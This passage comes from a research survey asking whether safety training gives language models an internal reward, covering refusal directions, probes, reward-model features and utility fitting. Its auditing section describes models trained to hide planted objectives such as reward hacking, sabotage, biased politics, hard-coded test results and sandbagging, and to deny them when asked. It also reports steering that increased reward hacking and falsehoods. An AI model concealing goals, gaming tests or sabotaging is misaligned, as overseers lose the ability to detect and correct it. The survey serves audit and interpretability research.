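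*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a different cause, namely what the base model can already predict. When a model learns to imitate a refusal, the push on each correct token's logit equals $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. An opening word with a probability of 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, while a later word with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01.

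Lyu and colleagues proved that if the base model is nearly certain of each token after some point in a response, supervised fine-tuning and DPO hardly change its predictions beyond that point. Small gradients at one training step leave the predictions for those tokens almost unchanged, so the gradients at the next step are small as well. The result holds for a limited number of sufficiently small steps.

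The measurements support a weaker version of this. The researchers took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful response, and measured the probability two Llama base models gave each next token. The probability rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. They reply that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do equally well. However, an average probability of 0.5 means an average push of 0.5, which is more than half of what the rare opening word receives. For the explanation to work, much of this remaining push would have to cancel out, which the proof does not show. It might cancel out because different examples favour different wordings of the same refusal.

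If the structure of the loss is the explanation, training should mainly change the beginning of a response, whatever the model learns to write. If the explanation is the base model's existing predictions, the change should extend as far as the new responses differ from what the base model would have written.

### Models trained to reason about safety

Models that write out their reasoning before they reply offer a partial test. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes training two 8-billion-parameter models to assess the user's intent, write a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. A simple rule gives a reward of one point if the decision matches the known nature of the conversation and the reply is not empty.

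Each trained model was compared with the same model before reinforcement learning, with both following the same instructions. The two diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision, and the divergence faded during the reply. It was still early in the response, but no longer confined to the first few tokens.

We rarely know exactly which word determined the reward, but here we do, because the rule depends only on the decision. Training also changed the assessment, because what the model writes there affects the decision that follows. The reply needed less change because it largely follows from the decision. With the decision set to "refuse", the reply was safe in every case, even before training.

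The results also depended on the choice of base model. When Ma and colleagues compared the trained models with the original models run without the special instructions, the divergence was large from the first token and remained large throughout, because the original models begin answering immediately. An implied reward calculated against this baseline would therefore include a lot of credit for following the format, which the instructions had produced without any training.

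The change went further still in Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, published in November 2026. They worked with reasoning models of 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. After a short stage of imitation on 100 examples, they used reinforcement learning with a safety reward made up of four scores from a grading model:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + \alpha_1 R_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha_2 R_{\text{consistent}} + \alpha_3 R_{\text{useful}}$$

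The scores measure whether the reasoning explicitly assesses safety, whether the reasoning and the answer are free of malicious content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers constructive advice. All four count equally by default. The divergence from the base model stayed high through both the reasoning and the answer on safety prompts, but stayed low on general prompts.

A comparison in the same paper suggests that grading the reasoning matters. Sun and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model using a single score for whether the response was safe. On a benchmark that checks answers and reasoning separately, 98.8% of this model's answers passed, but only 27.3% of its reasoning did. With the four-part reward, the figures were 98.9% and 77.9%, so checking only the final answers would have shown almost no difference. The two training recipes differed in other ways,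 but removing the reasoning score from the four-part reward also lowered the combined score on this benchmark from 78 to 52.

Sun and colleagues used a weak KL penalty on these smaller models (β = 0.001), so the models could move far from the base model. Some of the sustained divergence could therefore be a drift in style. The low divergence on general prompts makes style drift less likely to be the main cause, but the researchers also trained on general tasks, which would have helped keep the models close to the base model on those prompts.

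These results count against the idea that learning from sequences always confines the change to the opening of a response. They fit Lyu and colleagues' explanation better, because the base models would not usually have written a careful assessment of the user's intent. But they are not a clean test of that explanation, since both groups used reinforcement learning, whereas the proof covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

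### A preference for how a response begins

For the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, most of the implied safety reward can be described by the rule of opening with a refusal when a request looks harmful. A reward for avoiding harm would also favour refusing, but it would score a vague harmful answer above a detailed one. The implied reward would give two such answers nearly the same score if they began the same way, because the tokens that contain the details contribute so little to the log ratio. The simpler rule therefore better describes what safety training changed in these two models.

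This does not hold for every model. Ma and colleagues' training mostly produced a preference for certain assessments and decisions, while Sun and colleagues' training also changed the reasoning and the answer. Models that refuse exactly the same requests can therefore have very different implied rewards.

The totals are hard to compare for the same reason. In the earlier example, the opening of a refusal contributed a log ratio of about 3. A model that averaged a log ratio of 0.05 per token over 1,000 tokens of reasoning would reach a total of 50. At the same β, its implied reward for refusing would be about 17 times as large, even if it refused no more often.

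A shallow change in the output also does not imply that a model recognises harm only superficially. The network processes the whole prompt before it produces the first token of its reply. By the time "I cannot" appears, it must already have distinguished the question about killing a flatmate from the one about killing a frozen process, though the output probabilities do not show how.

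## Evidence from inside the network: refusal, recognition of harm and expected reward

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called the token's hidden state. The difference between the question about the flatmate and the one about the laptop is encoded in these numbers, and so is an internal reward, if the model has one. Researchers who have the model's weights can therefore look for a reward directly in the hidden states.

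### How to find a quantity and test whether the network uses it

Researchers often use linear probes. They record the hidden state $h$ at one layer for many prompts labelled harmful or harmless, then fit one weight for each number in $h$, so that the score $w^\top h+b$ is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far along it a prompt's hidden state lies. If the scores are also right for new prompts, that layer contains information about harmfulness. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but people or other models have to work out what each of their features responds to.

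A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. For example, it can detect the language of a prompt, which may make no difference to whether the model refuses. Harmful prompts also differ from harmless ones in topic and tone, so a "harmfulness" probe may be detecting one of those instead.

Some probe results don't hold up when checked more closely. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, first reported that a linear probe could pick the preferred of two replies 84.5% of the time, but after corrections the figure was about 61%. The first version also concluded that the network represents preference only as a comparison, with no separate score for each reply. Kirin later pointed out that a linear probe can't settle this, because scoring the difference between two replies is the same as scoring each one and subtracting: $w^\top(h_1-h_2)=w^\top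 h_1-w^\top h_2$.

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used linear probing, which they call a "non-causal measure", to compare three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters before and after six kinds of preference training. If training gave a model an internal score for good responses, preferences should become easier to read from its hidden states. Preferences did not become easier to read after proximal policy optimisation, the usual RLHF algorithm. However, all three models had already been through instruction training, and this extra round changed their average scores on a chat benchmark by 0.1 or less. Their behaviour hardly changed, so there is little reason to expect a change in their hidden states.

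To show that a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change that quantity while the network is running and see whether the behaviour changes too. They can strengthen it, set it to zero, or replace it with its value from another prompt. They can also make a change of the same size in a random direction to check whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) withdrew a claim about its models' internals because its probe had only correlational support.

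### Whether refusal has one direction or several

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which studied open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. It found that how far a model's hidden state lies along one direction largely determines whether the model refuses. The evidence came from interventions, so it goes beyond correlation.

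Later work found more than one direction that affects refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested. A cone is the set of directions made by mixing a few basic ones with positive weights, and every mixture had the same kind of effect on refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, estimated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned hate speech or crime, and others requests that were incomplete, asked for abilities the model lacks, or treated it as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect: the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The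 choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

A sparse autoencoder helped explain this by showing that many kinds of refusal shared a core of features, while a long tail of specialised features accounted for the differences in style. However, refusals of incomplete or impossible requests also depended on components outside the safety-related direction.

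A single number that controls refusal could be a score for how good refusing would be, or the output of a detector that triggers refusal. In either case, raising the number would make the model refuse harmless requests too, so a better clue is what normally makes it rise.

### Recognising harm and refusing are separate steps

Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so it is hard to tell a signal for harm from a signal for refusal. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, included harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

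Zhao and colleagues then tested the two directions by strengthening each one. They added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so that a harmful request called for a word of agreement. Strengthening the harmfulness direction on a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though it makes a model refuse the same request when no question is added. A model can therefore refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless.

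Two papers place recognition of harm and refusal in different layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a model that handles English and several Indian languages. The model's signal for harm was clearest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied a refusal grew towards the late layers and was almost unrelated to the harm direction (a similarity of at most 0.10). This helps explain how the model could detect harm in every language but refuse more consistently in some than in others. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe identified prompts as harmful partway through the network, but changing a single later step of the computation could still reverse the outcome.

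There is also evidence against a clean separation between recognizing harm and refusing. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the models where researchers could estimate both directions, the harm and refusal directions were 76% to 97% as similar as the measurement allows. Part of this similarity may come from the method. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request, the harmful and harmless groups are almost the same as the refused and answered groups, so the two directions will look alike however the network works. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by using the model's mistakes.

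*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined what the decision to refuse depends on. The main test used OLMo-3-7B because its developer publishes versions from throughout training. The directions that separate moral from neutral text had formed by the end of pretraining, and later training only rotated them by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction was mostly new. Its similarity to its nearest counterpart in the base model was 0.155, about twice what could easily occur by chance.

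Reblitz-Richardson then copied parts of the moral representation from one request to the other in 42 matched pairs. Copying more dimensions changed the model's moral judgements more, but it changed refusals no more than copying a single direction for harm did. About three quarters of what drove refusals lay outside the moral representation.

This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that a base model can continue a refusal once someone supplies the first words. The base model lacks a reliable signal to start one, and safety training seems to build that signal. But the causal test covered only one model, and others may differ. In a smaller comparison, Llama's refusals responded to broad moral content, and the result for Qwen was unclear. GPT-OSS, which reasons before it replies, responded to harm, but its own reasoning could also cause or prevent a refusal.

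### A trigger and a maximised score

Most of these results describe a trigger in which one signal detects harm, another starts a refusal, and the connection between them sometimes fails. A network that maximised a score would instead represent a value for each response it could give and favour the response with the highest value.

If a model can only comply or refuse, a trigger for refusal and a score for each option are equivalent descriptions. Suppose a detector outputs a number $z$ and the model refuses whenever $z$ is above 2. We could equally say that refusing is worth $z$, complying is worth 2, and the model picks whichever is worth more. Experiments that record only whether a model refused therefore can't distinguish the two.

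When there are three possible responses, a network that maximises a learned score can behave differently from one with a simple refusal trigger. For the flatmate question, suppose a network gives a value of −5 to complying, 1 to a bare refusal, and 3 to a refusal that suggests ways to settle the dispute. If researchers found the value of the helpful refusal and lowered it from 3 to 0, a network that maximised the score would switch to the bare refusal. If they raised the value of complying from −5 to −2, its choice would stay the same, because complying would still rank last. A simple trigger has no separate values to adjust, so changing its strength only makes the network more or less likely to refuse rather than comply.

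Cases like the detective novel are less helpful here. They can expose a crude trigger, but a model with a good enough detector would also handle them correctly, so handling them correctly doesn't prove that a model has a score.

None of the refusal experiments found separate values for different responses. A simple trigger for refusal is enough to explain their results. Models that reason before answering may work differently, since they can compare options in writing. But then the comparison is in the text, and the network might not contain any single quantity that summarises it.

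### Comparing internal signals with the training reward

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find the reward itself. A previous version of the paper, *Beyond Training Objectives*, used "implicit reward model" to mean the changes inside a network during RLHF that lead to high-reward outputs. It fitted a linear function to these changes to compare the result with the real training reward.

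In the main experiment of the current version, the researchers trained three small models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward was the sum of the ratings of the words in a text, divided by 5 and kept between −10 and 10. The ratings came from a list in which people had rated each word from −4 to +4. Because the reward depends on individual words, the researchers could check their estimates word by word.

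They selected the five layers whose weights had changed most during RLHF and passed the activations through sparse autoencoders. They then compared sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" as the internal reward for "great", and the negative of the distance between "awful" and "okay" as the internal reward for "awful". They trained a probe to predict these rewards and compared its predictions with the word list. The table also gives the average training reward before and after they switched off features that GPT-4 had labelled as relevant to the task.

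| Model | Rank correlation with the word list | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.042 | 2.07 | 1.96 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.093 | 1.95 | 1.69 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.023 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

The correlation for Pythia-160M was 0.093, which is close to zero, although Marks and colleagues describe it as high. It means the probe put about 55% of word pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. Only this model's result was statistically significant. For GPT-Neo, the probe scored "precious" at −0.81, although the word's training reward was 2.7.

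The probes got the sign right much more often, for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. But the researchers had supplied the signs when they put a minus sign in front of the distances for negative words. The result shows that the activations distinguish praise from criticism, a distinction a language model could probably make before RLHF. The baseline in the paper was a probe with random weights, so the comparison doesn't show what RLHF added.

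In a further experiment, probes performed a simpler task, telling rewarded text from unrewarded text, with over 99.8% accuracy. Some of the models had learned to be helpful and harmless and others to be toxic, and the researchers swapped the labels for the toxic models. The probes did equally well in both cases. A probe that detected toxicity rather than reward would give the same result, because swapping the labels only reverses the sign of its weights.

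Switching off the relevant features reduced the reward by 13% in one model, 5% in another and not at all in the third. These features therefore account for at most a small part of what the models learned from RLHF. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explain mechanistically how the features affect one another or the expected reward.

### Neurons that predict a correct answer

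Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found much stronger effects, but for a different kind of reward. Their reward is 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The value of a half-finished answer is the chance that the model will end up correct if it continues:

$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s_T)\mid s_t\big],\qquad \delta_t=\gamma V(s_t)-V(s_{t-1})$$

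Here $s_t$ is the text after step $t$, $s_T$ is the finished answer, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor close to 1. The prediction error $\delta_t$ measures how much a step changed the model's chance of success. If a paragraph raises that chance from 30% to 80%, the error is about +0.5.

Xu and colleagues trained one small network to predict the value from the hidden state and another to predict the error. They then discarded the neurons, meaning individual numbers in the hidden state, with the smallest weights. Predictions stayed about as good with less than 1% of the neurons left. Borrowing terms from neuroscience, they call the neurons that predict the value "value neurons" and those that predict the error "dopamine neurons". They found value neurons in several model families, on tasks that included mathematics, science questions, programming and following instructions.

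Predictions made before the model starts to answer are only moderately accurate. With the degree of pruning that worked best, their average AUC across four models and two sets of problems was 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Question length alone reached 0.62, so some of the signal may reflect how hard a problem looks.

To test whether the neurons matter, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in each of four layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, one layer at a time. The model's average accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%. Accuracy was 74.6% when they zeroed the same number of random neurons, and 76.4% when they zeroed neurons that a similar probe had selected for predicting the next token. The next table shows the effect of zeroing value neurons in layer 2 on several kinds of task.

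| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| Science questions (ARC) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| Factual recall (EntityQuestions) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

The neurons are important for reasoning in this model, but the experiment doesn't show that the model reasons badly because it has lost its estimate of success. The neurons might also carry something else that reasoning needs. Reasoning problems usually call for longer answers than factual questions, so damage that builds up from word to word would produce the same pattern. Xu and colleagues describe the interventions as preliminary and note that the selected neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations. A more specific test would be to raise or lower the estimate without destroying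 it and see whether the model became more confident or checked its work more often.

The dopamine neurons helped in choosing between steps. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four possible continuations and the probe picked one. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random picks. Xu and colleagues also tried picking the continuation with the highest implied reward, which reached only 63.5%. So in this test, the hidden states contained better information about success than the implied reward did. However, the researchers' search procedure used that information, so the result doesn't show that the model uses it when writing on its own.

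None of these tasks involved safety. A high value means the model will probably get the answer right, and a model may be just as likely to answer a dangerous chemistry question correctly as a harmless one. A safety reward would have to score the two differently. A model can also predict reward without pursuing it, just as a student can know they are about to fail an exam without that knowledge determining their answers.

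### A direction for preferences between tasks

The closest candidate for an internal score that drives choices comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly offered a model two tasks and recorded which it chose to complete. From these choices they calculated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's hidden states. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. A probe on a separate text encoder, which represents a task's content but not the model's preferences, did worse.

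When the researchers strengthened this direction on one task and weakened it on the other, Gemma's probability of choosing the first task rose to about 99%. Doing the opposite reduced it to about 1%, and using a random direction had no effect. The pattern held when one task was harmful and the other was not. This behaviour is much closer to maximising a score than anything in the refusal experiments, because each option has its own value and changing the values changes the choice. The direction also affected refusals of harmful requests.

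The direction still falls short of a safety reward. Gilg and colleagues measured preferences between tasks, whereas a safety reward must rank the possible replies to a single request. They did not compare the direction with any training reward, and they say it is not unique. Intervening along it did not produce a similar effect in Qwen.

Scores along the direction also depend on the character the model is playing. When Gemma played its default assistant, harmful replies scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones on its probe. When the prompt told the model to be evil, they scored 1.15 higher. With the text encoder, harmless replies still scored higher, though by a smaller margin, so the words of the conversation alone don't readily explain the reversal. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the direction represents what the current character prefers. A reward for safety should still rank harmful help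 low when a user asks the model to play a villain, because safety training is meant to cover such requests.

Models may also represent how their answers will be graded. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a direction in Qwen3.6-27B that separates prompts announcing automated grading from prompts announcing a human grader. Strengthening this direction affected falsehoods, violent actions and reward hacking in tests. The direction is obviously connected to training, but it represents the type of grader rather than the quality of the answer. The researchers take the result as evidence that a model can have different personas in different contexts.

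### What a separate reward model contains

There is one network in the RLHF process that certainly computes a reward, namely the reward model. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, examined two reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which they had trained on about 102,000 pairs of responses from safety datasets. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features and compared how active each feature was on preferred and rejected responses:

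$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

In this formula, $h_i^+$ is the total activity of feature $i$ on preferred responses, $h_i^-$ is its total activity on rejected ones, and $C$ is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the highest-ranked features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating. In a separate check on 500 random features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

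The highest-ranked feature, number 1472, had a score of 0.59, which means it was at least 3.9 times as active on preferred responses as on rejected ones. GPT-4o nevertheless described it as representing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. This may be because safe responses often name the harm being refused. If so, the description is right about the topic but misleading about what the reward model favours. Shi and colleagues selected features by their association with people's preferences, so a high score alone doesn't show how much a feature contributes to the reward.

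Even with a perfect account of these features, we would not know what a model trained on the reward has learned. During RLHF, the assistant receives only a score for each response from the reward model, so two reward models with completely different features would train it in the same way if they gave the same scores. The assistant also has a different task, since it has to choose its next word while the reward model judges finished responses. If opening with "I cannot" reliably gets a high score, the assistant can learn when to use those words without learning any of the 32 features.

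Reward models also have features that come from their own earlier training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open reward models and found that their values depended on the language model they were built from. Those built from Llama favoured words related to "agency", and those built from Gemma favoured words related to "communion". An assistant built from a different language model may not represent these things in the same way. The same limitation applies to the features that Beigi and colleagues found in their recovered reward.

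### What would count as an internal safety reward

An internal safety reward would have to assign values to possible responses or their consequences, so a signal that only classifies the request isn't enough. The values should rank at least three responses to the same request, such as a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal. They should also predict the model's choices on new requests better than a detector of harmful topics does.

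Evidence should also link the internal values to training. The most informative cases are the training reward's mistakes. If the reward gave high scores to some harmful responses, an internal copy of it should do the same, whereas a general harm detector would not. The match doesn't have to be perfect, since the model might have learned a somewhat different reward, but then the internal values should predict where its behaviour departs from the training reward.

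Finally, changing the values should change the model's choices to match. For example, raising the value of a partial answer should make partial answers more common without damaging the model's ability to write the other responses.

None of these studies meets this standard. Zhao and colleagues found a signal for harm that affects behaviour, but it represents how harmful the request is. Marks and colleagues compared internal signals with a training reward, but the match was weak. Xu and colleagues studied rewards for correct answers. Gilg and colleagues found values that drive choices in one model, but did not link them to what training rewarded. An internal safety reward may still exist, since a linear probe would miss one that the network represents nonlinearly.

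One useful experiment would be to train two copies of a model on opposite rewards and apply the same probe to both. A probe that detects toxicity should give similar scores in both copies, while the scores of one that detects an internal reward should reverse. Marks and colleagues had suitable models but trained a new probe for each one. Gilg and colleagues came closer by comparing the default Qwen-3.5-122B with a version fine-tuned to behave like a sadist. A probe trained on either version predicted essentially nothing about the other's preferences, so, at least in this model, the two versions did not seem to share a direction for what they favour.

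## Behavioural tests: planted objectives and the consistency of models' choices

Behavioural tests need only a model's replies, so outsiders can run many of them on commercial assistants without the weights they would need to look for a reward inside the network. In one kind of test, researchers secretly train a model to pursue an objective and see whether auditors can work out what it is. In another, they have a model make thousands of choices and check whether a single scale of value accounts for them.

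### Searching for a planted objective

In the best-known audit, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by Samuel Marks and colleagues, a model had a hidden reward-hacking objective and was further trained to conceal it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). Because the objective concerned reward itself, this audit bears most closely on whether a model pursues a reward. But it covered only one model, and it can't be repeated with people who already know the objective. In Taylor and colleagues' *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), auditors could not identify deliberately underperforming models from their replies alone.

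To get repeatable results, researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents. In July 2025, Bricken, Wang and colleagues reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel had uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results.

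Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models to imitate 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. The models often confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either examples of good answers alone or such examples together with penalties for confessing.

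The investigator, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and then submitted ten guesses at the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any of them was correct. The table gives its success rate with different tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated test with 106 scenarios | 30.9% |
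| Chat, plus replies from the model with its activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a second model that generated many varied inputs | 51.6% to 58.0% |

The extra information sometimes misled the investigator, because models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although on one model that was sceptical of AI regulation they raised successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. That model was one of 12 the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the improvement may be smaller on an unfamiliar model.

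The investigator's success at finding the same 14 behaviours depended heavily on how they were planted and concealed. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned the behaviours from documents and received the milder training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that learned them from conversations and received the stricter training. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

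Auditors are probably relying partly on traces of the training data. If they were reading an objective directly from behaviour, it should matter much less how the model had acquired it. The most successful tool prompted the models to continue raw text, and it worked best on the models trained on documents, where it identified 87% of the behaviours under the milder concealment training. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of its own behaviour can reproduce one, but a model whose safety behaviour came from RLHF may never have seen such a description.

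The audits also differ from the statistical recovery of a known reward in what counts as success. An auditor's finding that "this model favours Russia's interests" is a short rule that predicts replies to new prompts, so it meets two of the three requirements in the theory section. But the auditor can't tell from this rule how the model would rank a mild bias against a blatant one, or how much accuracy it would give up for either. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours by training on text, without a reward, so auditors can find an "objective" in a model that was never rewarded for it.

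Developers already use such audits. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), tested Anthropic's procedure on three models trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, so the result applies only to open sabotage.

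Planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that arise unplanned. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and interpretable part of its representations, whereas behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Researchers can also check a guess about a planted behaviour against what was planted. An auditor of a commercial assistant has no such known answer, and the model might not have any objective that can be stated in a sentence.

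### Fitting thousands of choices to one scale

Researchers can also test whether all of a model's choices follow a common ranking of outcomes. Economists describe such a ranking with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much an agent values it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues applied this idea to 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

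The researchers fitted the answers with a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model used in RLHF. It supposes that the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average $\mu$, with a standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time. With 500 outcomes there are nearly 125,000 possible pairs, so a good fit summarises the model's choices with far fewer numbers, an average and a standard deviation for each outcome.

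The fit improved with model size. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, made up less than 1% of the triples sampled from the largest models. The value these models placed on a gamble also came closer to the average value of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems had emerged. Some of the values were disturbing. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

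This is the strongest behavioural support for a common scale, but the scale ranks states of the world, whereas a safety reward ranks replies to a request. Knowing that a model prefers parrots to cash doesn't help much in predicting whether it will explain how to make a bomb. The fitted utilities also reflect everything that affects the model's choices, including what it learned before any safety training, so a utility fitted to the aligned model's choices alone has the same problem as a reward calculated with a uniform base model.

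Mazeika and colleagues suspect that pretraining is an important cause. The utilities of different companies' models became more alike as the models grew, which they suggest is because the models learned from overlapping text. Consistent choices would therefore not show that RLHF had produced them. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to ask the base and aligned models the same questions and compare their rankings.

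### Wording, order and cycles

Models often favour whichever option comes first or is labelled "A". Mazeika and colleagues dealt with this by asking each question in both orders and combining the answers. Suppose a model chooses one option 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second. The combined figure is 60%, a mild preference for that option. A model that chose it 60% of the time in either order would get the same score, even though the order didn't affect its choices. A model that always picked the first option would score 50% on every pair, and so would count as indifferent between all the options.

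One can defend this as removing a bias from the measurement, as pollsters do when they rotate the names on a list. That is reasonable for estimating the model's average preferences, but the order of the options may predict its answer to a particular question better than the utility does.

Wording raises the same difficulty. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes tests that compare a model's stated preferences with its choices when a question is reworded or placed in a new context. The tests include the classic choice between treatment programmes, where one guarantees that some people are saved and the other is a gamble. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of asking affects the gap between stated and revealed preferences. If that gap depends on the method, a researcher can't simply treat the revealed preferences as the true ones, because another method might reveal different ones.

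Chawla, Thompson and Young, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), looked for inconsistency that remains after controlling for wording and order. Seven open models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people in a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit. Each set had 50 items, and every pair appeared in both orders, with four wordings and random labels.

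Their test relies on a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. Any model with one score per item and the same kind of random noise on every score has this property. Nearly all the combinations of model and task violated it by more than chance would allow, and the violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

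Chawla and colleagues propose that the models switch between several orderings, each consistent in itself. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings, with equal probability, each time it answers:

| Ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. These choices form a cycle, although each answer came from a consistent ranking. A weighted sum of several rewards, unlike switching between rankings, can't produce a cycle because it is still one score. Training on several rewards would therefore not by itself explain these results.

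On many of the tasks, a mixture of orderings predicted new choices better than a single ordering. But these orderings may not represent values. The mixture for OLMo 3 7B had the equivalent of 4.86 equally weighted orderings for city populations, compared with 2.43 for the moral dilemmas. There is only one correct ranking of cities by population, so the extra orderings must reflect something else, such as different kinds of mistake. The method also recovered the right orderings in simulated data less reliably once there were five of them.

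The test doesn't quite refute the model in *Utility Engineering* either, because that model lets the amount of noise differ between outcomes. Take three outcomes with average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The formula above gives 63% for the first over the second, 92% for the second over the third, and 74% for the first over the third. Strong transitivity requires at least 92% for that last pair, so a single scale with uneven noise can violate it. This may explain why Chawla and colleagues' own method found just one ordering for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas. But no set of averages can produce a true cycle like the one from GPT-OSS, except by chance.

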